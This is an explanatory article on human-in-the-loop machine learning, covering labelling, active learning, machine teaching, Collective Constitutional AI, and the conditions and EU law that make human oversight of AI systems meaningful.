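# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: what people contribute beyond labels, and what feedback, curricula and explanations change

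## How a model is trained and where people come in

Human-in-the-loop machine learning means training or running a learning system so that people's input repeatedly affects what it learns or decides. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program derives its behaviour from data, whereas older software follows rules a programmer wrote. People enter the process at many points. Annotators mark the pedestrians in video from a test car, raters compare two answers from a chatbot, pathologists redraw the border of a tumour that a program has outlined, and loan officers accept or overturn a program's recommendation. Seeing how the effects of these acts differ requires a rough picture of training.

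### A small classifier

Suppose a clinic wants a program to pick out the patient messages that need an answer the same day. A program that sorts inputs into categories is a classifier. The clinic's technician describes each message by two numbers: x₁ is the count of words that name a symptom, and x₂ is 1 if the patient wrote at night and 0 otherwise. The model is the formula that turns these numbers into a probability p that the message is urgent:

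p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The parameters w₁, w₂ and b are the numbers that training adjusts, and w₁ and w₂ are also called weights. A large language model is the same general kind of model, but with billions of parameters or more.

To make training data, a nurse reads old messages and labels each one as urgent (y = 1) or not urgent (y = 0). The loss measures how badly a prediction misses its label. A common choice is −ln p for an urgent message and −ln(1 − p) for one that is not urgent, where p is the model's predicted probability that the message is urgent. With this choice, a confident mistake gives a much larger loss than a hesitant one.

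Training repeats a short cycle. In the first half, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes it, the system makes predictions for a batch of examples and compares each prediction with its label to get the loss. In the second half the algorithm works out, for each parameter, which direction would raise the loss, and moves the parameter a little the other way. This move is a gradient step. For the clinic's model the rule is

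new w = old w − η(p − y)x

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. (The rule for b is the same with x replaced by 1.)

Every parameter starts at zero, so p = 0.5 for any message. The first message has two symptom words, the patient sent it at night, and the nurse has marked it urgent. The loss is 0.69. With η = 0.1, one step sets w₁ to 0.1 and both w₂ and b to 0.05. The model now gives the same message a probability of 0.57, and the loss falls to 0.55. If the nurse had marked the message as not urgent by mistake, every parameter would have moved just as far in the opposite direction.

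The size of the step depends on p − y. An urgent message that the model already rates at 0.98 therefore moves the parameters only one twenty-fifth as far as the same message rated at 0.5, so a nurse who spends the afternoon labelling obvious cases teaches the model little. The step also raised the weight on the hour, not just the weight on symptoms. The nurse labelled the message "urgent" without giving a reason, and the update rule can't distinguish the feature she had in mind from one that happened to be present.

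The clinic cares about generalization, meaning how well the model does on messages it wasn't trained on. The usual check is to hold back some labelled messages and test the model on those. But if urgent messages in the archive mostly came at night, the held-back ones did too, and a model that relies on the hour to judge urgency will pass the test. It will fail when the clinic opens a night line for prescription renewals and routine messages start arriving at night too.

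### From the classifier to a language model

Chatbot developers use the same gradient steps, in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that over 100 independent experts helped write, divides the work into six stages: collecting and cleaning data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring and updating after deployment.

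In pretraining, a language model reads enormous quantities of text and predicts each fragment from the ones before it. The correct fragment is already in the text, so no annotator has to provide it. According to the report, pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

Post-training refines the resulting base model for particular uses. One method, supervised fine-tuning, continues training on a smaller data set chosen for the purpose, such as radiological images or well-written answers to questions. Another, reinforcement learning, scores each of the model's outputs with a number called the reward and adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The reward can come from human preferences, often through a reward model that predicts them, or from an automatic check, such as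 running code the model wrote to test whether it works.

Deployment is when the system goes into real use. In the clinic example, this is when the classifier starts sorting the live inbox. Training can continue afterward, since developers often gather users' reactions and fine-tune the model again.

Pretraining uses the most data and computing power, but much of the human work happens at other stages. According to the report, post-training needs only moderate computing power but is "highly labour-intensive", and data curation can also take a lot of human work.

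### What people can supply

Supervision, in the narrow sense, means supplying the correct label or answer for a training example. The nurse does this, and so does an expert who writes a full reply for a chatbot to imitate. For a long time, this was nearly all that people contributed. *Introduction to Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning*, the opening chapter of a textbook, estimated that "probably 90%" of applications ran on supervised learning, and gave the example of the thousands of hours people had spent labeling sensor data for autonomous vehicles.

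People can supply more than labels. *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) also lists demonstrations, corrections, rankings and evaluations. A demonstration provides a whole answer, so it is supervision in the narrow sense. A ranking is not, because it shows only which reply a rater prefers, and both replies may be wrong. The main roles are listed below by what each contribution changes, with the clinic as the example.

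| What a person supplies | At the clinic | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels or answers (supervision) | A nurse marks a message as urgent. | It sets the target with which the loss compares a prediction. |
| The choice of examples | A nurse looks out messages that sound harmless but describe a heart attack. | It changes the data from which the gradient steps come. |
| Judgements of outputs | A nurse says which of two sorted inboxes she would rather work from. | It changes the reward, or the model that predicts the reward. |
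| An order | A senior nurse puts plain cases first and doubtful ones later. | It changes the sequence in which examples reach the model. |
| Reasons | A nurse points out that the hour has no bearing on urgency. | It changes which features the model may rely on, once the technician builds the objection into the data or the loss. |
| Goals | The clinic decides that a missed emergency is worse than ten false alarms. | It changes what the labels, the loss or the reward measure. |
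| Review of decisions | A receptionist checks the urgent pile before telephoning anyone. | It changes the final decision, and the parameters only if her corrections return as training data. |

Goals and reasons are the easiest to overlook because they often enter before any training starts. The technician's choice to count symptom words was already a human judgement about what matters. Natarajan and colleagues trace the idea of giving a machine advice to the "advice taker" that the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in 1959. In later work, advice took the form of extra terms in the reward, a selection of features, or a starting structure that training then refined.

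Review also raises the question of who makes the final decision once the system is running. Natarajan and colleagues contrast two cases. In the first, a program recommends videos and people send it corrections, but the program still decides what to show. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee, and a program suggests that she reconsider. She can keep the prescription because the pain is acute, or change it because the patient never mentioned the diabetes. Natarajan and colleagues would reserve the name human-in-the-loop for the first case and call the second AI-in-the-loop. Their stronger point is that accuracy may be a fair test of the video program, but the clinical system should be judged by the patient's health, which a more accurate program does not guarantee.

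One person can fill several of these roles in a single project, with different results. In *Segmentation, Classification and Interpretation of Breast Cancer Medical Images*, Vázquez-Lema, Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues (2024) worked with a pathologist on just over 1,000 tissue images. The first task was segmentation, which meant colouring each region of a slide by type, such as carcinoma, fat or dead tissue. The pathologist corrected the mistakes in 19 machine-coloured images, and the team credits him with a better segmentation model. The second task was to identify the patient's genetic subtype of cancer from the image. The pathologist pointed out the areas the model should concentrate on, but classification did not improve.

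The most likely explanation is that pathologists can recognize fat by sight, whereas the subtype depends on gene activity, and even the standard laboratory stains match it imperfectly. The dataset was also small and unbalanced, with almost half the images in one of the five classes. One project with one pathologist cannot show how often expert guidance fails in this way, but it is a reason not to assume that expert input helps wherever it is used.

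### Who controls the learning

*Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023), a widely used survey, distinguishes approaches mainly by who decides when and how people contribute. In active learning, the system stays in control and picks the examples for a person to label. In interactive machine learning, the person and the system share control and interact more closely. In machine teaching, a domain expert has control and decides what to convey. Alongside these three, the survey covers curriculum learning, which presents examples in a structured order, and explainable AI, which aims to show people why a model reached its answer.

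Vázquez-Lema and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, arrange the scheme as a timeline. Feature design and curricula come before learning, the three methods that differ in who has control come during it, and explanation comes after. They put work on whether a system is usable, useful and trustworthy in a separate category beyond learning.

Who controls the learning process is a separate question from what people contribute to it. People could provide a label, a comparison or a reason whether the system selects the queries or an expert runs the whole process. Some methods are therefore hard to classify in this scheme. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues classify reinforcement learning from human feedback as interactive machine learning because human judgements shape the model throughout, but a rater who compares pairs of answers that someone else selected, under instructions that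 someone else wrote, has fairly little control.

Curriculum learning is an odd member of the human-in-the-loop family because it may involve no person at all, although Mosqueira-Rey and colleagues describe it as something human experts do. It needs a scoring function, which is a rule that gives each example a difficulty score. The rule can be mechanical, such as the length of a message or the loss that another model incurs on it, so a script can sort the examples. Vázquez-Lema and colleagues more cautiously say that the scoring function is hard to define and that human expertise is one thing that can help.

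An explanation, by contrast, gives a person something to read but may leave the model unchanged. If the clinic's program displays "night-time message" as its main reason for calling a message urgent, w₁, w₂ and b stay the same. Someone has to act on the explanation by dropping the feature, changing the loss or choosing another model. The breast cancer project used explanations to choose among models. After the pathologist's hints had failed to improve classification, the team asked him to assess its models' explanations. It used his assessments in its search over hyperparameters, the settings that developers fix before training begins, so that it could judge models by the quality of their reasons as well as their accuracy.

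### The human share in 2026

Models now do a growing share of this work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that synthetic data, which algorithms generate, is making post-training less labour-intensive. In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model instead of examples from human annotators. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. In mathematics and programming, automatic checks can replace the human judge.

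The change has gone furthest inside the companies that build the models. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the production codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025, according to the website The State of AI. Claude has also become better at choosing what to try next, which has long seemed a more human part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test that compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

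Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reported in September that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by August. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that the share had been below 1% in February, and that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy. According to the same article, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records, Claude studied how staff and models carried them out, and separate Claude models graded the degree of automation.

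The work that remains with people is mostly setting goals and reviewing results. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with its programming tool, people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it. The more a person knew about the subject, the more work Claude did per instruction.

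People review only a small part of what the systems do. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of its agents' work each week, and that roughly the 50 with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to a human reviewer.

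## What makes human participation meaningful

Anthropic can truthfully say that it has people in the loop, although they read very few of the transcripts that its monitoring flags. A clinic can say the same if its receptionist clicks "confirm" on every message its classifier marks as urgent. A patient who hears "people in the loop" will probably take it to mean that a person controls the system, which is a stronger claim.

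*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the meanings of "human in the loop" to three traditions. In aviation, the human is a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate about autonomous weapons, it is someone who authorizes consequential actions. In machine learning, it is someone whose interactions with the system can train it further. The nurse who labels old messages is in the loop in the machine-learning sense, but labelling does not let her stop a bad decision next week. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) likewise note in *Humanwashing* that learning loops "are not designed to provide oversight". They use "humanwashing", a term modelled on "greenwashing", to mean talk of human involvement that presents a system in the best possible light and omits its downsides.

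### From presence to control

Human control of a system requires that a person is present, can notice an error, can change the outcome, and has the time and incentive to do so. Saying that a human is in the loop establishes only that the person is present.

Suppose a classifier sorts a clinic's messages, and a receptionist checks the ones marked urgent before she phones anyone. She may catch a false alarm, but she will miss a heart attack filed as routine because she never sees that message. More training wouldn't help her, since the problem is which messages the clinic shows her.

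A person who notices an error may still be unable to correct it. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to influence a system. Its examples are a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that disregards the reviewer's actions by default. An option can be real even if it is unattractive, such as an expensive shutdown of a whole production line.

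Even if the receptionist's corrections take effect, she may have only seconds for each message, or her manager may require a written report whenever she overrules the program but not when she agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that such a rule may lead a reviewer who can't easily explain her doubts to let the output stand. They also describe a hiring manager who has to pick the best candidates and police the program's fairness. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Boredom can do as much damage. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that any normal person's mind would wander, the oversight fails even though the overseer means well.

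*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that appear to provide control but leave the reviewer without the practical capacity for independent judgement. It proposes replacing claims about humans in the loop with explicit checks of the reviewer's expertise, time, evidence, authority and organizational protection. Protection is easy to forget, but a reviewer who stops a profitable system needs to know that she will keep her job.

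### Four tests

Sterz and colleagues define human oversight as effective if and only if the overseer has causal power (she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation), self-control (she can choose an action and carry it out) and fitting intentions (she wants to reduce the risk). They argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person who also wants to reduce the risk. All four conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting.

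Lawmakers have been vaguer about what makes human participation meaningful. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws and policy documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human input to be "meaningful". None of the seven defines the term precisely, but together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information without depending on its advice.

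These accounts are about people who supervise a running system. The conditions can be restated as four tests that also cover annotators, users and the people a system affects.

| Test | Question | How the clinic could fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | Would a different input have changed the result? | The receptionist marks a message as routine, and the software books an urgent call anyway. |
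| Understanding | Does the person know enough to tell a good result from a bad one? | She sees a score of 0.91 but not the message. |
| Authority, with time to use it | May the person act on her judgement, and does the job let her? | She may overrule the program but has four seconds per message. |
| Standing | Do those affected have a say in the goals? | Nobody asked the patients whether a missed emergency is worse than ten false alarms. |

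Influence and understanding correspond to causal power and epistemic access. Authority includes self-control and the working conditions that support good intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly argues that designing the overseer's job to include a stimulating task and some autonomy helps people stay attentive and motivated.

The standing condition comes from a different literature, on public participation in design. Sterz and colleagues neither include nor need it, because they ask only whether oversight reduces risk. But a receptionist could pass the other three tests while faithfully serving a goal that the patients would reject.

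The influence test depends on what would have happened in other circumstances, so an approval rate can't settle it. If the classifier makes no mistakes in a given month, a careful reviewer and an inattentive one will both approve everything. A manager could tell them apart by mixing in cases with known errors. According to Green, some regulators treat too much agreement with an algorithm as a sign that its decisions are solely automated. Green objects that an algorithm needing many overrides should be improved or withdrawn. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask what the reviewer would do with a bad output rather than set a quota for disagreement.

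### Blame without control

Giving someone responsibility without control can be harmful. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had limited control, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full throughout the accident. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe and had kept the reactor running, but the headlines attributed the accident to human error.

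In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognize her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Within days the local police chief said Uber would likely not be at fault, and he didn't rule out charges against the safety driver.

The operator is not always blamed when a machine fails. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the public held the manufacturer responsible. Elish points out that the accidents became public slowly, after months of inquiry had already traced the fault, and that the technicians could not see that the machine had malfunctioned.

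People who oversee a system without a meaningful choice may sense how little control they have. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

Imperfect human review has serious arguments in its favor. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) points out that a human in the loop gives people confidence that somebody will bear the consequences of a harmful mistake and so has an incentive to avoid it. Reviewers also catch some errors. Green finds the evidence on their accuracy mostly discouraging, but cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's mistakes. Even a weak reviewer gives a rejected applicant someone to complain to and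 leaves notes that an auditor can read.

But the incentive works only on someone who can act on it. Punishing the safety driver does not restore the Volvo's brakes. Green describes how Detroit police arrested the wrong man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators rather than the officials and vendors who had chosen the system, although by his own account it was wrong 96% of the time.

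Green would therefore move the main check to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any planned human review works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. This keeps the valuable part of the accountability argument, because the people who choose the system must answer for it. A human reviewer can still contribute, as long as her presence doesn't excuse those people from responsibility.

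### Three hard cases: a web user, a clerk and an annotator

A CAPTCHA is a small puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots, and some services use the answers as training labels. Suppose eleven users label the same picture and the service keeps the majority answer. One user's answer decides the label only if the other ten split five to five, so each user has almost no influence alone, even though the eleven together fully control the label. The user doesn't know what the label is for, and she can't refuse without losing access to the page. Nobody asked her whether the model should exist. Her work is useful, but her participation fails all four tests, or at best passes the influence test only as part of the group.

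In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warn against "participation washing", which is presenting people's involvement as empowering when it is merely useful to the developer. They distinguish between participation as work, as consultation and as justice.

In the second case, a bank clerk approves every credit score. Her record alone doesn't show that she is a rubber stamp, since the scores may all have been sound. Whether her review is meaningful depends on whether she sees the applicant's file, whether she has time to read it, and what happens to her and to the application if she says no. Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the human is supposed to have and whether anyone has produced evidence of it. If the bank has no such evidence, it shouldn't cite the clerk as a safeguard. Even if she reviews the scores well, her review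 gives applicants no say in what the score should measure.

A paid annotator who compares chatbot answers has more influence than the web user because her judgements help train the reward model, which shapes the chatbot. She may also understand the subject well, but she usually lacks authority. If the rubric (the written scoring instructions) rewards a confident tone, she must prefer a confident answer even when she thinks a hesitant one is more honest. She can use her own judgement only where the rubric leaves room for it, and when annotators disagree, someone else decides what to do.

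Working conditions affect how well an annotator can use even the limited room she has for judgment. Pay by the item penalizes slow reading, and fear of losing the contract gives her a reason not to question the rubric. Pay also varies widely. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, an experiment with Anthropic's models, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) paid US raters at least $15.50 an hour, California's minimum wage at the time. *TIME* reported in January 2023 that workers in Kenya who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through a contractor, took home less than $2 an hour. Decent pay lets annotators give the work time and attention, but they would need more to have standing, such as a right to challenge the rubric and get an answer.

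### A public panel drafts a model's principles

Members of the public can also help write the rules used to train a model. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, developers write a constitution, which is a list of principles such as "Choose the response that is most respectful". A model applies these principles when it compares possible responses, and its choices guide the training. Huang and colleagues set out to let the public write a constitution.

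The participants were 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, and screened to exclude people who had never heard of generative AI. They used Polis, an online deliberation platform where people vote on one another's statements. Each participant had to vote on at least 30 statements, or on all of them if there were fewer, before adding any. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything the method couldn't use, which left 275 statements.

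The team then sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns and scored each statement s as follows:

GAC(s) = P(agree with s | group A) × P(agree with s | group B)

GAC stands for group-aware consensus, and each P is the estimated probability that a random member of the group agrees. A statement supported by 95% of group A and 50% of group B scores only 0.475, although it may have a comfortable majority overall. The team took statements from the top of the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. Since neither factor can exceed 1, every included statement had the support of at least 72% of each group.

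*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step toward more democratic alignment but warns that it involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring rule does prevent the larger group from simply outvoting the smaller one, but it protects a minority much less if that minority is too small or too scattered to form its own group. Up to 28% of either group could also object to a statement and still lose.

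Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. One used a public constitution and the other used Anthropic's. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped, but the public one put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. On a test of whether models fall back on stereotypes when a question leaves out key facts, the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions. The two models scored almost the same in general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).

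Human raters found no significant difference in helpfulness between the two models. On a second measure, the public model had an Elo score of 0 and the other model had 22. That gap is barely significant and means the higher-scoring model would win about 53 of 100 comparisons. The paper labels this score "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it is hard to tell which model the raters thought was safer.

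The public model's answers matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had asked for impartiality, so the model may have been following their principles when it declined.

The panel as a group therefore passes the influence test. It is less certain how closely the model follows any particular principle. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of this, and *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and evaluating constitutions, noted that nobody had yet investigated it.

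Participants had more limited authority, since the researchers wrote 21 seed statements to start the discussion, set the cut-off, merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. The researchers also removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. When two principles conflicted, the model made the trade-off. Participants could shape the chatbot's rules but had no vote on whether to build or release it.

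Abeba Birhane and colleagues caution in *Power to the People?* (2022) that including people in a project is not the same as giving them power over it, and that developers can co-opt participation for their own ends. By that standard, the experiment is a good consultation. It isn't participation washing, because the votes changed the model and the team published the data and its own choices along with the results. But it would be participation washing if a company cited such a panel as proof that the public governs its models.

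### What European law requires

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorized by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

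The word "solely" is an obvious loophole. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside the rule because a human plays some part. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, narrowed the loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated her score, it gave her only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that lenders made the actual decisions.

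The CJEU held that calculating the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. On a narrower reading, the CJEU reasoned, the applicant could not get an explanation from either the agency or the bank. The agency would not owe her one because it made no decision, and the bank couldn't give her one because it didn't know how the score worked.

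A lender is therefore unlikely to avoid Article 22 by having a clerk approve every score. But Verfassungsblog (2023) stressed that the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. The outcome might be different if a lender's staff often departed from the score for reasons of their own.

The EU's AI Act goes further by specifying what the reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, which include many hiring and credit-scoring tools, so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on the system, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. These abilities cover influence, understanding and part of authority, but they don't give the people affected a say in the system's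 goals.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into certain products that other EU safety laws already regulate. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management.

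## Who chooses the examples: the person as oracle, partner or teacher

During training, much of a person's influence on a model depends on who picks the examples. In active learning, the algorithm picks them. In machine teaching, the person does, and in interactive machine learning, the two share the choice over many quick, small rounds. Researchers use the term "oracle" for a person who only answers the algorithm's questions.

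### One threshold, learned three ways

The number of examples a model needs can also depend on who picks them. Suppose the clinic's technician gives each message a severity score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The nurse calls a message urgent if it scores at least 0.62. The program has to find this threshold, and its error is the distance between its estimate and 0.62. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of problem to compare learning with teaching.

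If the nurse labels n messages drawn at random, the threshold must lie between the highest-scoring message she marked as not urgent and the lowest-scoring one she marked as urgent. Neighbouring scores are about 1/n apart on average, so the error is of order 1/n. Reducing the error to 0.001 therefore takes on the order of 1,000 labels.

An active learner first selects a message at 0.5 for the nurse to label. The nurse answers "not urgent", which rules out the lower half of the range. The learner next selects a message at 0.75 and then one at 0.625. The nurse labels both "urgent", so the threshold must lie between 0.5 and 0.625. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so its length after n answers is 1/2ⁿ. After ten answers, it is 1/1,024, slightly less than 0.001.

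A nurse who knows her threshold can do better still. She shows the program a message at 0.6195, marked not urgent, and one at 0.6205, marked urgent. Any threshold that fits both is within 0.001 of hers. For a smaller error, she would need a closer pair but still only two examples.

| Approach | Who picks the next example | The person's role | Labels for an error of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Nobody | Labels whatever comes | About 1,000 |
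| Active learning | The algorithm | Oracle | About 10 |
| Interactive machine learning | Both | Partner | Depends on how they share the choice |
| Machine teaching | The person | Teacher | 2 |

### The active-learning loop

Real messages have many features, so there is usually no midpoint to ask about. Developers commonly start with a pool of unlabelled examples instead. A person labels a small seed set, and the developers train a first model on it. The model then predicts a label for every example left in the pool, and a rule called a query strategy selects the next batch for the person to label. The developers retrain the model after each batch and repeat the cycle. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) ran ten rounds of this loop to train classifiers that detect hostility to immigrants in German TikTok comments. They started with 30 labelled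 comments and added 50 per round, for a total of 530.

The best-known query strategy is uncertainty sampling, which selects the examples on which the model is least sure. One version uses the margin between the two likeliest labels, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) do in *DALL*, a system for labelling text:

margin(x) = P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x)

Here y₁ and y₂ are the labels the model considers most and second most likely for example x. If the clinic's model gives a message a 0.55 probability of being urgent, the margin is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10. A second message with a probability of 0.98 has a margin of 0.96, so the first goes to the nurse because its margin is smaller. This choice suits gradient training, since a label that confirms a confident prediction barely changes the parameters. On the severity scale, the model is least certain at the midpoint of the remaining interval, so uncertainty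 sampling picks the same point as the halving procedure.

Another strategy, query by committee, picks examples on which several models or rules disagree. A message is worth a person's time if ten rules split five to five over it, but probably not if they split nine to one.

A serious weakness of uncertainty sampling is that it tends to miss the model's confident mistakes. Suppose a patient describes a heart attack in such mild words that the model puts the probability of urgency at 0.03. The margin between the two classes is 0.94, so the algorithm may never show the message to the nurse. An oracle can correct only what the algorithm shows her, so the nurse would have to act as a teacher to supply this example herself.

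### What the two-example result assumes

The theoretical measure of how few examples a teacher needs is the teaching dimension. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that fits that concept and no other concept the learner considers. The concept's teaching dimension is the size of its smallest teaching set, and the teaching dimension of a whole class of concepts is that of its hardest member. For thresholds on a list of messages it is 2, because the teacher needs the two messages on either side of the boundary. (If every message is urgent, one example is enough, namely the lowest-scoring message.)

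This small number depends on several strong assumptions. The teacher knows the exact threshold, makes no labelling errors and can find or write messages as close to the threshold as she likes. The learner considers only thresholds on the severity score and never contradicts an example. The teacher also knows that the learner works this way.

Zhu and colleagues show why the last assumption matters with the example of teaching a line through the origin, such as y = 2x. A learner that only fits the data can get the slope from one example, x = 1 and y = 2. But many learners include a penalty that pulls the slope toward zero. With a penalty weight λ, the slope learned from one example is xy / (x² + λ), so if λ = 1, the same example teaches a slope of 1. To teach the right slope with x = 1, the teacher has to give the false label y = 4. If she doesn't know λ, no finite set of examples lets her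 teach the slope exactly, although she can test the learner along the way and adjust.

The classic theory covered learners that keep every hypothesis consistent with the data. *The Teaching Dimension of Linear Learners* (2015) points out that the theory's results don't carry over to modern learners, which find a single hypothesis by optimization. The paper worked out teaching dimensions for three such learners, including logistic regression, the kind of model the clinic uses.

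Someone who already knows the threshold could of course just type it in. Zhu and colleagues reply that people often know which cases belong in a category but can't express that knowledge as parameters. This is probably true of the nurse, who has never heard of 0.62. But then she has to search for two messages on either side of her own boundary, and the count of two leaves out that work. (The same mathematics also describes an attacker who sends a spam filter carefully designed emails to shift its threshold.)

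### How people taught a robot

According to the theory, a teacher should start with examples at the decision boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people do. They asked 31 paid participants at the University of Wisconsin–Madison to teach a humanoid robot "graspability", meaning whether a person can pick up an object with one hand.

Each participant first placed cards with photographs of common objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other. The researchers used each card's position as the participant's personal rating of the object, between 0 and 1. The participant wrote "graspable" or "not graspable" on the back of each card, then taught the robot by holding up cards and saying their labels, using as few cards as she thought necessary. The researchers had programmed the robot only to follow movement with its gaze, so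 that every teacher would have the same experience. They didn't tell the participants that it wasn't learning.

No participant started at or near the boundary. Twenty began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with another object. When asked why, most said they wanted to begin with clear examples. Participants used about eight cards on average.

Khan and colleagues sorted the sequences into three strategies. Fourteen people alternated between the two ends of the scale and moved inward, 14 worked along it in one direction, and three showed only graspable objects. These three were all among the 16 participants who could speak freely to the robot. They explained why their objects were graspable, and may have felt that stating the rule made counterexamples unnecessary. The other 15 participants could say only "graspable" or "not graspable", and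 all showed both kinds of object.

### Why a clear example can teach more

The participants' choices look wasteful if the robot considers only graspability, but a real object has many other features, any of which a learner might focus on. *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners* (Zhu, 2012) lists dozens for a squirrel, including that it is brown, shy and difficult to catch.

In Khan and colleagues' model, every object has d features with values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Only the first feature matters, and its true threshold is ½. The learner considers a threshold on any single feature, in either direction, and picks at random among those that fit the examples so far. The teacher shows one positive example, with value a on the relevant feature, and one negative example, with value b. The learner's expected error is then

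R = [(½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

where c is the total length of the intervals that still contain possible thresholds on irrelevant features. Two random values differ by ⅓ on average, so with ten features, nine of them irrelevant, c is typically 3.

If the teacher starts at the boundary, a and b are both almost ½, so the range of possible thresholds on the right feature has almost no length, compared with 3 for the wrong features combined. The learner will nearly always pick a wrong feature and be right half the time, so R is 0.50. With the most extreme pair, a = 1 and b = 0, the right feature accounts for one quarter of the total length, and R falls to 0.44. The exact optimum, a = 0.94 and b = 0.06, is barely better. If there are no irrelevant features, c is 0 and the boundary is the best place to start.

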